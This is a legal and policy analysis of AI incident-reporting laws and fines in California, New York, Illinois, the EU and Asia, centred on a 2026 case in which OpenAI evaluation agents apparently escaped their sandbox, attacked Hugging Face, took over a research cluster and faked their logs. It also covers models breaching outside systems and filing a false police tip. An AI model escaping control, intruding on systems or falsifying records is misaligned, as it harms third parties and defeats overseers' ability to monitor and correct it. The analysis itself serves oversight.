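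OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network starting on July 13, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and notified Hugging Face and the public on July 21. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the shared message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had limited the scope of METR's investigation.

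Other disclosures followed. After reviewing its past cybersecurity tests, Anthropic announced on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Meta also disclosed an intrusion into an outside organization's systems. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

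### Whether the intrusion was reportable

Of the three laws, only California's was in force in July. There were no known injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the intrusion could qualify only under the deception category. In late July, Arnold and Llerena examined each element of that category and found some uncertainty in all of them. Facts that have come out since then strengthen the case for reporting, though more on some elements than on others.

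The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so by trying to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. They also thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is good evidence of deception against OpenAI. The agents' use of stolen passwords at Hugging Face would not count, because that deceived Hugging Face and not OpenAI.

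The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents defeated OpenAI's controls when they reached the internet, which they were not meant to have access to, but they did so mostly by exploiting software flaws, which is not the same as deception. The faked logs fit the definition better, provided that they helped the agents avoid detection. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running them on these evaluations. Oddly, under this definition, a developer that monitors its models less is also less likely to have to report anything, because there is less monitoring for a model to subvert.

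SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking against assigned targets, so Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply. The agents' first messages and unauthorized internet access also came during training, which was not an evaluation. The exclusion fits better in another case that KQED describes, in which a researcher asked a preliminary version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off computer system and send a message. Mythos did so, then also found a way onto the wider internet. The test was designed to elicit the escape, but arguably not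 the wider internet access.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. Almost any gain in capability makes a model somewhat more dangerous, and they see a large gap between a break-in with limited losses and a disaster that kills dozens of people. But one could reasonably argue that the incident qualifies, because catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. The harm was not on a catastrophic scale, but the requirement concerns risk, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were approaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". The statute doesn't specify what the risk must have increased from, so either conclusion is possible.

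On the facts known by late August, OpenAI would have had good grounds to file a report, but the state would have struggled to win a penalty for failing to file one, because the company could have seriously disputed at least two elements. Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper problem: a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether catastrophic risk has increased, until someone has investigated. Reports are supposed to prompt that investigation, but the developer needs its results to know whether the incident meets the definition.

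If the intrusion was reportable, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. Counting from July 20, a report would have been due by August 4. Counting from the warning signs in late May, it would have been due in mid-June, several weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public in a blog post well before August 4, but a blog post does not count as a report to the Office of Emergency Services. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

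### The state's answer and the SB 1047 comparison

At a joint legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR published its findings about the faked logs 16 days later. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and California sued OpenAI in November.

A spokesperson for the office defended the narrow definition to Mission Local, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. The legislature did choose a narrow law, and a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "very light-touch". An emergency agency would also gain little from hearing about every stolen password at a technology company. But in the Hugging Face intrusion, a developer's own models attacked another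 company without instructions. A definition could include that kind of attack and still leave out ordinary security breaches.

The deception category seems to have received little attention even in the legislature. In its background paper for the August hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only category that could have applied to the event under discussion.

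SB 53's yearly review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", although Governor Newsom's office said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The review does not cover "critical safety incident", and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to change that definition. The office could publish guidance on how it interprets the deception category, which might help companies in doubtful cases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law have consequences across the country and abroad. This is especially true of the definition of "critical safety incident", which two other states have copied.

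Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion through "multiple state pathways". The text mostly supports this. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to tell the attorney general about an "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm in one of four ways:

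- a model autonomously doing something no user had requested;
- the theft, leak, escape or misuse of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The intrusion fits two of these, because nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and the controls that should have isolated them failed. SB 1047 did not require deception or injury, and its reporting rule had no exception for evaluations. It did require a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, such as $500 million in damage from crimes a model committed with limited supervision. OpenAI could have contested that increase, much as it could contest the increase in catastrophic risk under SB 53. But the increase did not have to be material under SB 1047, and a model that had just broken into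 another company unsupervised would have been strong evidence of it. Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion.

The earlier bill might also have led to a report much sooner, because an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet in late May. If that was enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general within days, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would surely have argued that nobody yet understood what the team had seen.

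It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill would have required companies to do more to prevent loss of control, and its security, care and audit requirements support that view. But its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. OpenAI was running an evaluation, so the bill would not have prohibited the test, though it would have given the state more ways to hold the company responsible.

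### Stolen weights and a false police tip

Suppose hackers copy a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been harmed. The developer does not have to report the theft under any of the three laws, because the weights category requires death or bodily injury. The deception category would not apply either, because people took the weights and no model deceived its developer. It might apply if the model had copied itself out by deceiving the company. California's data breach law requires companies to disclose some hacks, but it protects personal information, not model weights.

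The most serious gap in the definition is that a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights until the theft has led to an injury. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and the thief can remove its safeguards and use it for years. Early notice would let the government look for the thief and warn likely targets. Even after an injury, the developer may never learn that the attack relied on its stolen model. SB 1047 would have counted theft of weights as a safety incident without an injury if it increased the risk of critical harm, as the theft of a frontier model by criminals almost certainly would have.

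In the second, much smaller case, Anthropic reported on October 9, 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's spam filter caught the tip, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Haiku, a small and cheap model, may not be a frontier model, since that depends on how much computation went into training it. Even if it is, nobody was hurt, and the model misled the police, not Anthropic. A false tip is also weak evidence of a risk of mass death. If officers had acted on the tip and injured an innocent person during an arrest, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control, but only if a court accepted that submitting one unwanted form counts as losing control of a model.

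The law is right not to treat this incident as a catastrophe warning. But the police needed to hear about it quickly, and a confidential report to an emergency agency in California would not have ensured that. For small incidents with an identifiable victim, a duty to notify the victim would be more useful than a wider duty to notify the state. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive made a related demand for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

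### Proposals to widen the definition

Arnold and Llerena would remove the injury requirement for the most serious events, so that developers would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if no one was hurt. More generally, they would have developers report what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. That could include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They argue that a wide definition is manageable because the reports are so short.

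The main drawback of requiring developers to report all unexpected misbehavior is over-reporting. METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so such a rule could produce thousands of reports a year. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report a developer sends, and it could miss a serious warning among so many. It is also unclear whether the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would count as one incident or 700. Companies may also look less hard for problems if they have a legal duty to report every one they find.

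Arnold and Llerena partly answer this. Developers would need to report only the most severe events quickly and could cover the rest in periodic reports, with data anonymized and aggregated where appropriate. A company could send a simple notice first and the details later if urgent reporting would distract it from containing an incident. The law would also set a minimum standard for risk assessments, including those of unreleased models, to stop companies from avoiding bad news by testing less. This standard would also improve the internal-use summaries.

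"Unexpected" would still be a poor trigger, because only the developer knows what it expected. A more workable rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to a computer outside the developer's control, or whenever someone steals a frontier model's weights. An engineer could determine whether either had happened without deciding what counts as deception or estimating catastrophic risk. This rule would miss some important events, including the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on July 19, so it would need to add to the existing categories, not replace them.

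A wider definition would not make the reports more informative. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first disclosure left unanswered, many of them raised by the researcher Stephen Casper. These include how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the models toward extreme measures, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A short and plain statement does not have to answer any of these questions. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to investigate and to set the contents of reports by regulation.

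New York already has some of this power. The amending bill from the New York State Senate lets the new office write rules to carry out the act and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could demand a fuller account of each incident. It might also require periodic reports of near misses, although a developer could argue that such a rule goes beyond the four categories the legislature chose. Rulemaking lets a state respond within months to something like the Hugging Face intrusion, but it leaves developers less certain of their duties and depends on an agency with enough expertise to write good rules.

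OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, proposed its own amendments in a LinkedIn post on August 21, 2026. It asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for behavior that could get past another organization's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

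The proposal would fill a gap in SB 53, which does not require anyone to monitor a model in training. OpenAI found in hindsight that its reasoning monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the proposal's published wording requires only monitoring and doesn't explicitly mention reporting what the monitors find. It would also leave out events that don't threaten a third party's secrets, as the table shows.

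| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Under SB 1047's text? | Within OpenAI's proposed monitoring? | Within Arnold and Llerena's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Probably not, without evidence of deception | Arguably, as a failure of controls | Yes, if confidential information was at risk | Yes |
| Stolen weights, no injury yet | No | Almost certainly | No, if people stole them | Yes |
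| False police tip | No | Probably not | No | Possibly, as unexpected behavior |

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that extra requirements could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would have to pay for monitoring technology and safety staff. He accepted that the safeguards might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI. OpenAI had made a similar point to Newsom a year earlier, warning that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs. The objection is serious if the monitoring duty covers every frontier developer, but much weaker if it covers only large ones. According to The Next Web, Calvin welcomed the specific request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release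 is still new to policymakers.

### New bills in December 2026

OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, on December 7, 2026, the day the next session opened. She chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and had said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsoring the bill, according to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

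Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses AB 1 provided legislators fix some technical problems, and writes that it "brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been in the first place". Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, goes much further. It would limit the share of computing power a company could devote to AI research and development, and could let the state restrict how fast capabilities advance.

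Neither bill changes what developers must report now. A California bill that passes in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, unless the legislature passes it as an urgent measure. Congress could intervene before then. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). New York's office could use its rulemaking power sooner, once the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

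## Incident reporting in the European Union and Asia

The EU AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which it defines by harm that has already happened. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 3*, it is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
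- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition of a serious incident has a far lower casualty threshold than the American definition of catastrophic risk. A single death is enough, so the EU definition can cover slow or scattered harm, such as separate deaths to which a chatbot's advice contributed. The word "indirectly" widens the definition further by covering cases where a person acts on a system's bad output and the action causes the damage. However, the EU has no equivalent of the American deception category, so a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone has not caused a serious incident.

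### Two reporting routes

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, or as safety components of regulated products. The supplier must report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for product rules) in the country where it occurred, and the regulator then informs the Commission. Some reports go to the AI Office instead, including those about certain systems whose supplier also built the underlying general-purpose model.

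*Article 55* is the reporting rule that matters for frontier developers because it covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. It requires developers of these models to report incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but it does not specify a number of days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign its safety chapter.

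| Outcome | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states) | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

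These deadlines are outer limits. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a company must normally report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and it can send an incomplete report first. The countdown starts when the company or, where applicable, the organization using the system becomes aware of the incident. Under the Code, it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The difference would have mattered in July 2026, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

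The Code requires much more information than the "short and plain statement" that the American states accept. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, lists what a report must contain: a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The developer can leave the root cause out of its first report. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also look for incidents by following the news and incident databases and by giving users and outsiders a way to report problems.

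The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. The Act also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report to Brussels could therefore also help protect Americans.

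Under Article 73, but not Article 55, a company investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. OpenAI's case shows why such a rule would help with general-purpose models, because the company erased the agents' messages to one another when it rebuilt an internal service on July 8.

### What applies now

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in sensitive areas from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for those in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

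Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new dates as applying to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so on a strict reading its reporting duty began on August 2, 2026 as planned. But the test for whether a system is high-risk is in the postponed part, so it is hard to see which systems the duty could apply to before December 2027. Article 73 therefore probably has little or no practical effect until then, though this is not explicit in the Act. The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 was based on the old timetable.

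The amendments did not postpone Article 55. It has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the weeks before that date, when the duty to report already existed but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

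### Whether a model under test is on the EU market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. OpenAI was testing its models internally, so it could argue that the Act did not apply.

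That argument is weak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If OpenAI had released it in the EU, as seems likely, running it in an internal test did not take it off the market. But most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and for that model the exclusion is a serious obstacle. There are at least three ways around it, though none is certain to work.

The research model might legally be the same model as one already on sale, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as part of a single model's lifecycle. If both came from the same run, the duties that apply to the released model would also cover the research model.

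A company can also bring a model within the Act by using it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use in the EU. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that whatever stays in-house is outside the Act. This argument would be good against a developer whose staff in Dublin used an unreleased model for their daily work, but it is weaker for a test run on American computers.

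The Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines by its purpose, as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI was trying to run a closed test, so the incident does not fit this definition well.

However, OpenAI would need the exclusion to cover all of its agents. A serious incident can be an indirect result of a system's behavior, so the research model's status matters much less if the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol made a real contribution to the attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident but warn that similar ones in future may escape the duty. That could happen if none of the developer's agents ran on a public model.

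### Whether a cybersecurity breach is enough

The definition refers to an AI system, while Article 55 regulates models. This causes little difficulty for agents, because the European Commission considers that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system.

It is harder to tell whether the intrusion led to one of the four listed outcomes, which do not include cybersecurity breaches. Nobody is known to have died or fallen ill. Hugging Face is important to AI developers but probably does not count as critical infrastructure, and it recovered, so the disruption was not irreversible. Damage to property would have to be "serious", which the Act does not define or tie to a sum of money.

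The fundamental-rights category is more likely to apply. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and this category, unlike the other three, does not require the harm to be serious. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. If that included personal data about people in Europe, a regulator could argue that the incident led to a breach of data protection law. The regulator would still have to identify which obligation was breached and who breached it, which is difficult because nobody told the agents to steal the data.

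The rules are clearer for companies that signed the Code's safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and it expressly includes cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights by a person or the model itself. A break-in at another company by a developer's own agents easily fits that wording. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, so its report would have been due by July 25. Unlike the three American laws, the Code would also cover the theft of a frontier model's weights before anyone was hurt.

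The more natural reading of the Code's five-day deadline is that signatories have agreed to report a serious breach even if it causes none of the four harms listed in the Act. This is disputable, because the Code exists to help companies comply with the Act and cannot rewrite it, so the deadline could apply only to breaches that also cause one of those harms. But each of those harms already has its own deadline, so a separate deadline for breaches would then add little. The Code does not say how serious a breach must be, and Latham & Watkins' *GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting as an open question.

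OpenAI probably had to report the intrusion under the Code, but it is uncertain whether the Act alone required it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful than Bastians and Herbosch. The uncertainty would matter more for a company like Meta, which refused to sign the Code and could rely on the narrower list in the Act.

### Reports and cases so far

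The AI Office has received at least one report, from OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion, which the company also disclosed to the public. OpenAI did not file an official report on the "RubyGems" incident, which was discovered later and is named after a code registry for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) about the missing report, and said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

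In October 2026 the Commission sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company that had filed full reports under the Code would already have answered some of these questions.

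The Commission had not opened a formal case by December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a spokesperson's statement that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January, which could end in fines. They also suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. This would avoid the argument over what counts as a serious incident, because Article 55 separately requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development. The argument over research models would remain. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's reach.

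The problem extends beyond these two companies. On September 18, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### China, South Korea and Japan

China has the shortest deadlines. Its National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, in force since November 1, 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a significant incident to the provincial internet regulator. If the incident affects critical information infrastructure, the operator has one hour to tell the police and the authority responsible for its sector. An incident is generally significant if, for example, it exposes personal data on more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

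These rules protect networks and data, and they apply whether the attacker is a person or a model. The operator of the damaged network must report the incident. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agents broke into another Chinese company, the victim would have to report once the damage was large enough, but the laboratory might not have to unless its own systems had also been damaged. The rules would not require a report if a model escaped its developer's control without damaging a network, or if it helped a user design a pathogen.

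China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, mentions AI for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risk. It does not require developers to report model failures. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content, but exempt models that a company develops without offering to the public.

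South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, comes closer to the American laws. Its safety duties apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold set by government decree, and that meet further conditions. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to AI safety accidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. These duties can cover catastrophic model failure because they do not depend on a network breach or an injury. However, the act sets no deadline for reporting a particular accident, so the ministry might learn of one only from the company's general account of its risk management. A separate law gives online service companies 24 hours to report a hack of their own systems.

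Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, has no penalties and does not require companies to report incidents. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and the government must analyze cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, then offer guidance and advice. The act covers research as well as products, so a Japanese official investigating a model's escape from a test would not have to argue, as in Europe, about whether the model was on the market. But the official would have to rely on the company to report the escape voluntarily. Other Japanese laws do require reports, such as the privacy law, which covers leaks of personal data.

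### Harm, breach or warning sign

Laws can require a report when a model has done harm, when the model or someone else has broken through a security barrier, or when the model's behavior suggests that something worse could follow. The EU AI Act requires reports of harm, and the EU's Code adds security breaches to the Act's list. China requires reports of damage to networks and data. Only the American deception category is based on a warning sign, and it is narrow.

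The type of reporting rule affects when a regulator would have heard about the Hugging Face intrusion. Under a rule based on harm, it might never have heard, because the damage was modest. The Code's breach rule required a report within days of July 20, after the attack ended but while other companies could still check their systems for the same agents. Only a rule based on warning signs could have led to a report before the attack, since an agent had reached the internet without permission on May 26.

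A requirement to report earlier is harder to enforce, though. A breach usually has a victim, who can go to the authorities if the developer stays silent, but the evidence of what happened on May 26 was inside OpenAI, whose leaders missed its significance. A duty to report warning signs would therefore work only if developers also had to monitor their models during training and testing, and to pass what they found to someone who could recognize the danger.

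## Fines and what they deter

A developer that hides an incident or ignores its own safety framework risks a civil penalty. In California, New York and Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. These penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which $1 million is a small sum. The European Union can fine the largest developers hundreds of times as much.

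### The maximum penalties

| Law | Maximum | Who brings the case | Can private people sue over a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Employees can sue over retaliation; otherwise unclear |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | No |
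| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Not under the Act, but they can complain to the AI Office |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | Science ministry | Not under the act |

In all three states, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer for any of four breaches:

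- failing to publish or submit a required document, or producing one that does not meet the law's requirements;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its framework;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

Illinois adds a fifth violation, failing to get the yearly audit. The fine depends on how severe the violation is, so a court could impose much less than the maximum.

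In New York and Illinois, a state agency can also impose a small penalty without going to court. After a hearing, it can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the required statement of its owners and contacts, or for leaving false information in it uncorrected. A company that did not file for a year would owe $365,000 plus any unpaid fees.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* both rule out private lawsuits over violations. California's SB 53 has no such clause. According to the text in AGORA, only the attorney general can recover the penalty. Someone who lost money because of a violation might still try to sue under the state's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that other statutes forbid. SB 53 also lets certain employees sue if a developer punishes them for reporting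 a danger. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

*Article 101* covers more kinds of misconduct than the state penalties do. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, withholding requested information or supplying misleading information, refusing access to a model for an evaluation, or failing to take corrective measures. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The state penalties don't require this, apart from the good-faith exception for false statements. A developer that made an honest and careful mistake about its framework might therefore owe a penalty in California but not in Europe.

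The €15 million figure matters for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less. It lets the EU substantially fine a well-funded laboratory that has sold almost nothing, which the American states cannot penalize under these laws. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* notes that the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer does not face separate fines from member states for the same breach of those rules.

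South Korea's maximum fine is about a fiftieth of California's. The ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a local representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that neglected its safety duties would therefore not be fined unless it also ignored an order. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the law's first year.

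### What counts as one violation

None of the state laws explains how to count violations, and the count can change the total fine far more than the difference between $1 million and $3 million. If a developer promises in its framework to run a security check on every model every day, then skips the checks on three models for 100 days, that could count as one violation, three, or 300.

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
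|---|---|---|---|
| The broken promise | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each day | 100 | $100 million | $298 million |
| Each model on each day | 300 | $300 million | $898 million |

The last column counts every violation after the first as "subsequent," even within a single lawsuit. A developer would argue that a violation is subsequent only if it happens after a court has penalized an earlier one. If a court agreed, the New York and Illinois figures would be the same as California's.

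Developers have a good argument that the larger penalty in the New York and Illinois laws applies only once to a continuing failure. Both legislatures wrote "for each day" into the $1,000 penalty and left those words out of the larger one, which suggests they didn't intend it to accrue daily. California's SB 53 has no daily penalty to compare, and its instruction to construe the act liberally helps the attorney general argue for daily counting.

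California courts have counted violations broadly under other laws. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's supreme court counted one violation, with a maximum penalty of $2,500, for each customer the sellers had misled. If a court applied the same method to a false statement about catastrophic risk that 10,000 people had read, the maximum under SB 53 would be $10 billion, which a judge seems very unlikely to accept. A court seems more likely to count by model or by broken promise, which would usually keep the total in the millions or low tens of millions of dollars.

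The European ceiling depends much less on how infringements are counted. The Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine, so a longer one raises the fine toward 3% of turnover but does not multiply it by the number of days.

### Failing to disclose and causing harm

The state laws mainly punish developers for what they fail to publish or report, and every penalty can apply even if nobody was hurt. Suppose a developer publishes a sound framework, follows it and reports on time, but its model still helps a terrorist kill 100 people. The developer owes no civil penalty under any of the three laws, though the families could sue it for damages. Another developer that publishes its framework a month late and harms nobody could owe up to $1 million.

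A court could treat a violation that led to deaths as more severe and set a higher fine, but the maximum stays the same. If a developer skipped a promised safeguard and 100 people died as a result, the fine for that single violation would be at most $1 million, or $10,000 per death.

The penalty for breaking a framework comes closest to regulating dangerous conduct, since a framework can contain promises about testing and safeguards, but the developer decides what to promise. The original RAISE Act went further by banning the release of unreasonably risky models. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) lists a maximum of $10 million for violating the section that contained that ban. The amendments that removed the ban also cut the maximum for a first violation by 90%.

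The EU can also fine a developer before anyone is hurt. Because Article 55 regulates risk itself, the Commission could fine a company for inadequate safeguards even if its paperwork was complete and accurate.

### The deterrence calculation

Economists usually analyze fines with a model that Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money compares what it gains by breaking a rule with the fine it can expect to pay. The fine deters the company if

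chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

which means that

fine > gain ÷ chance of detection

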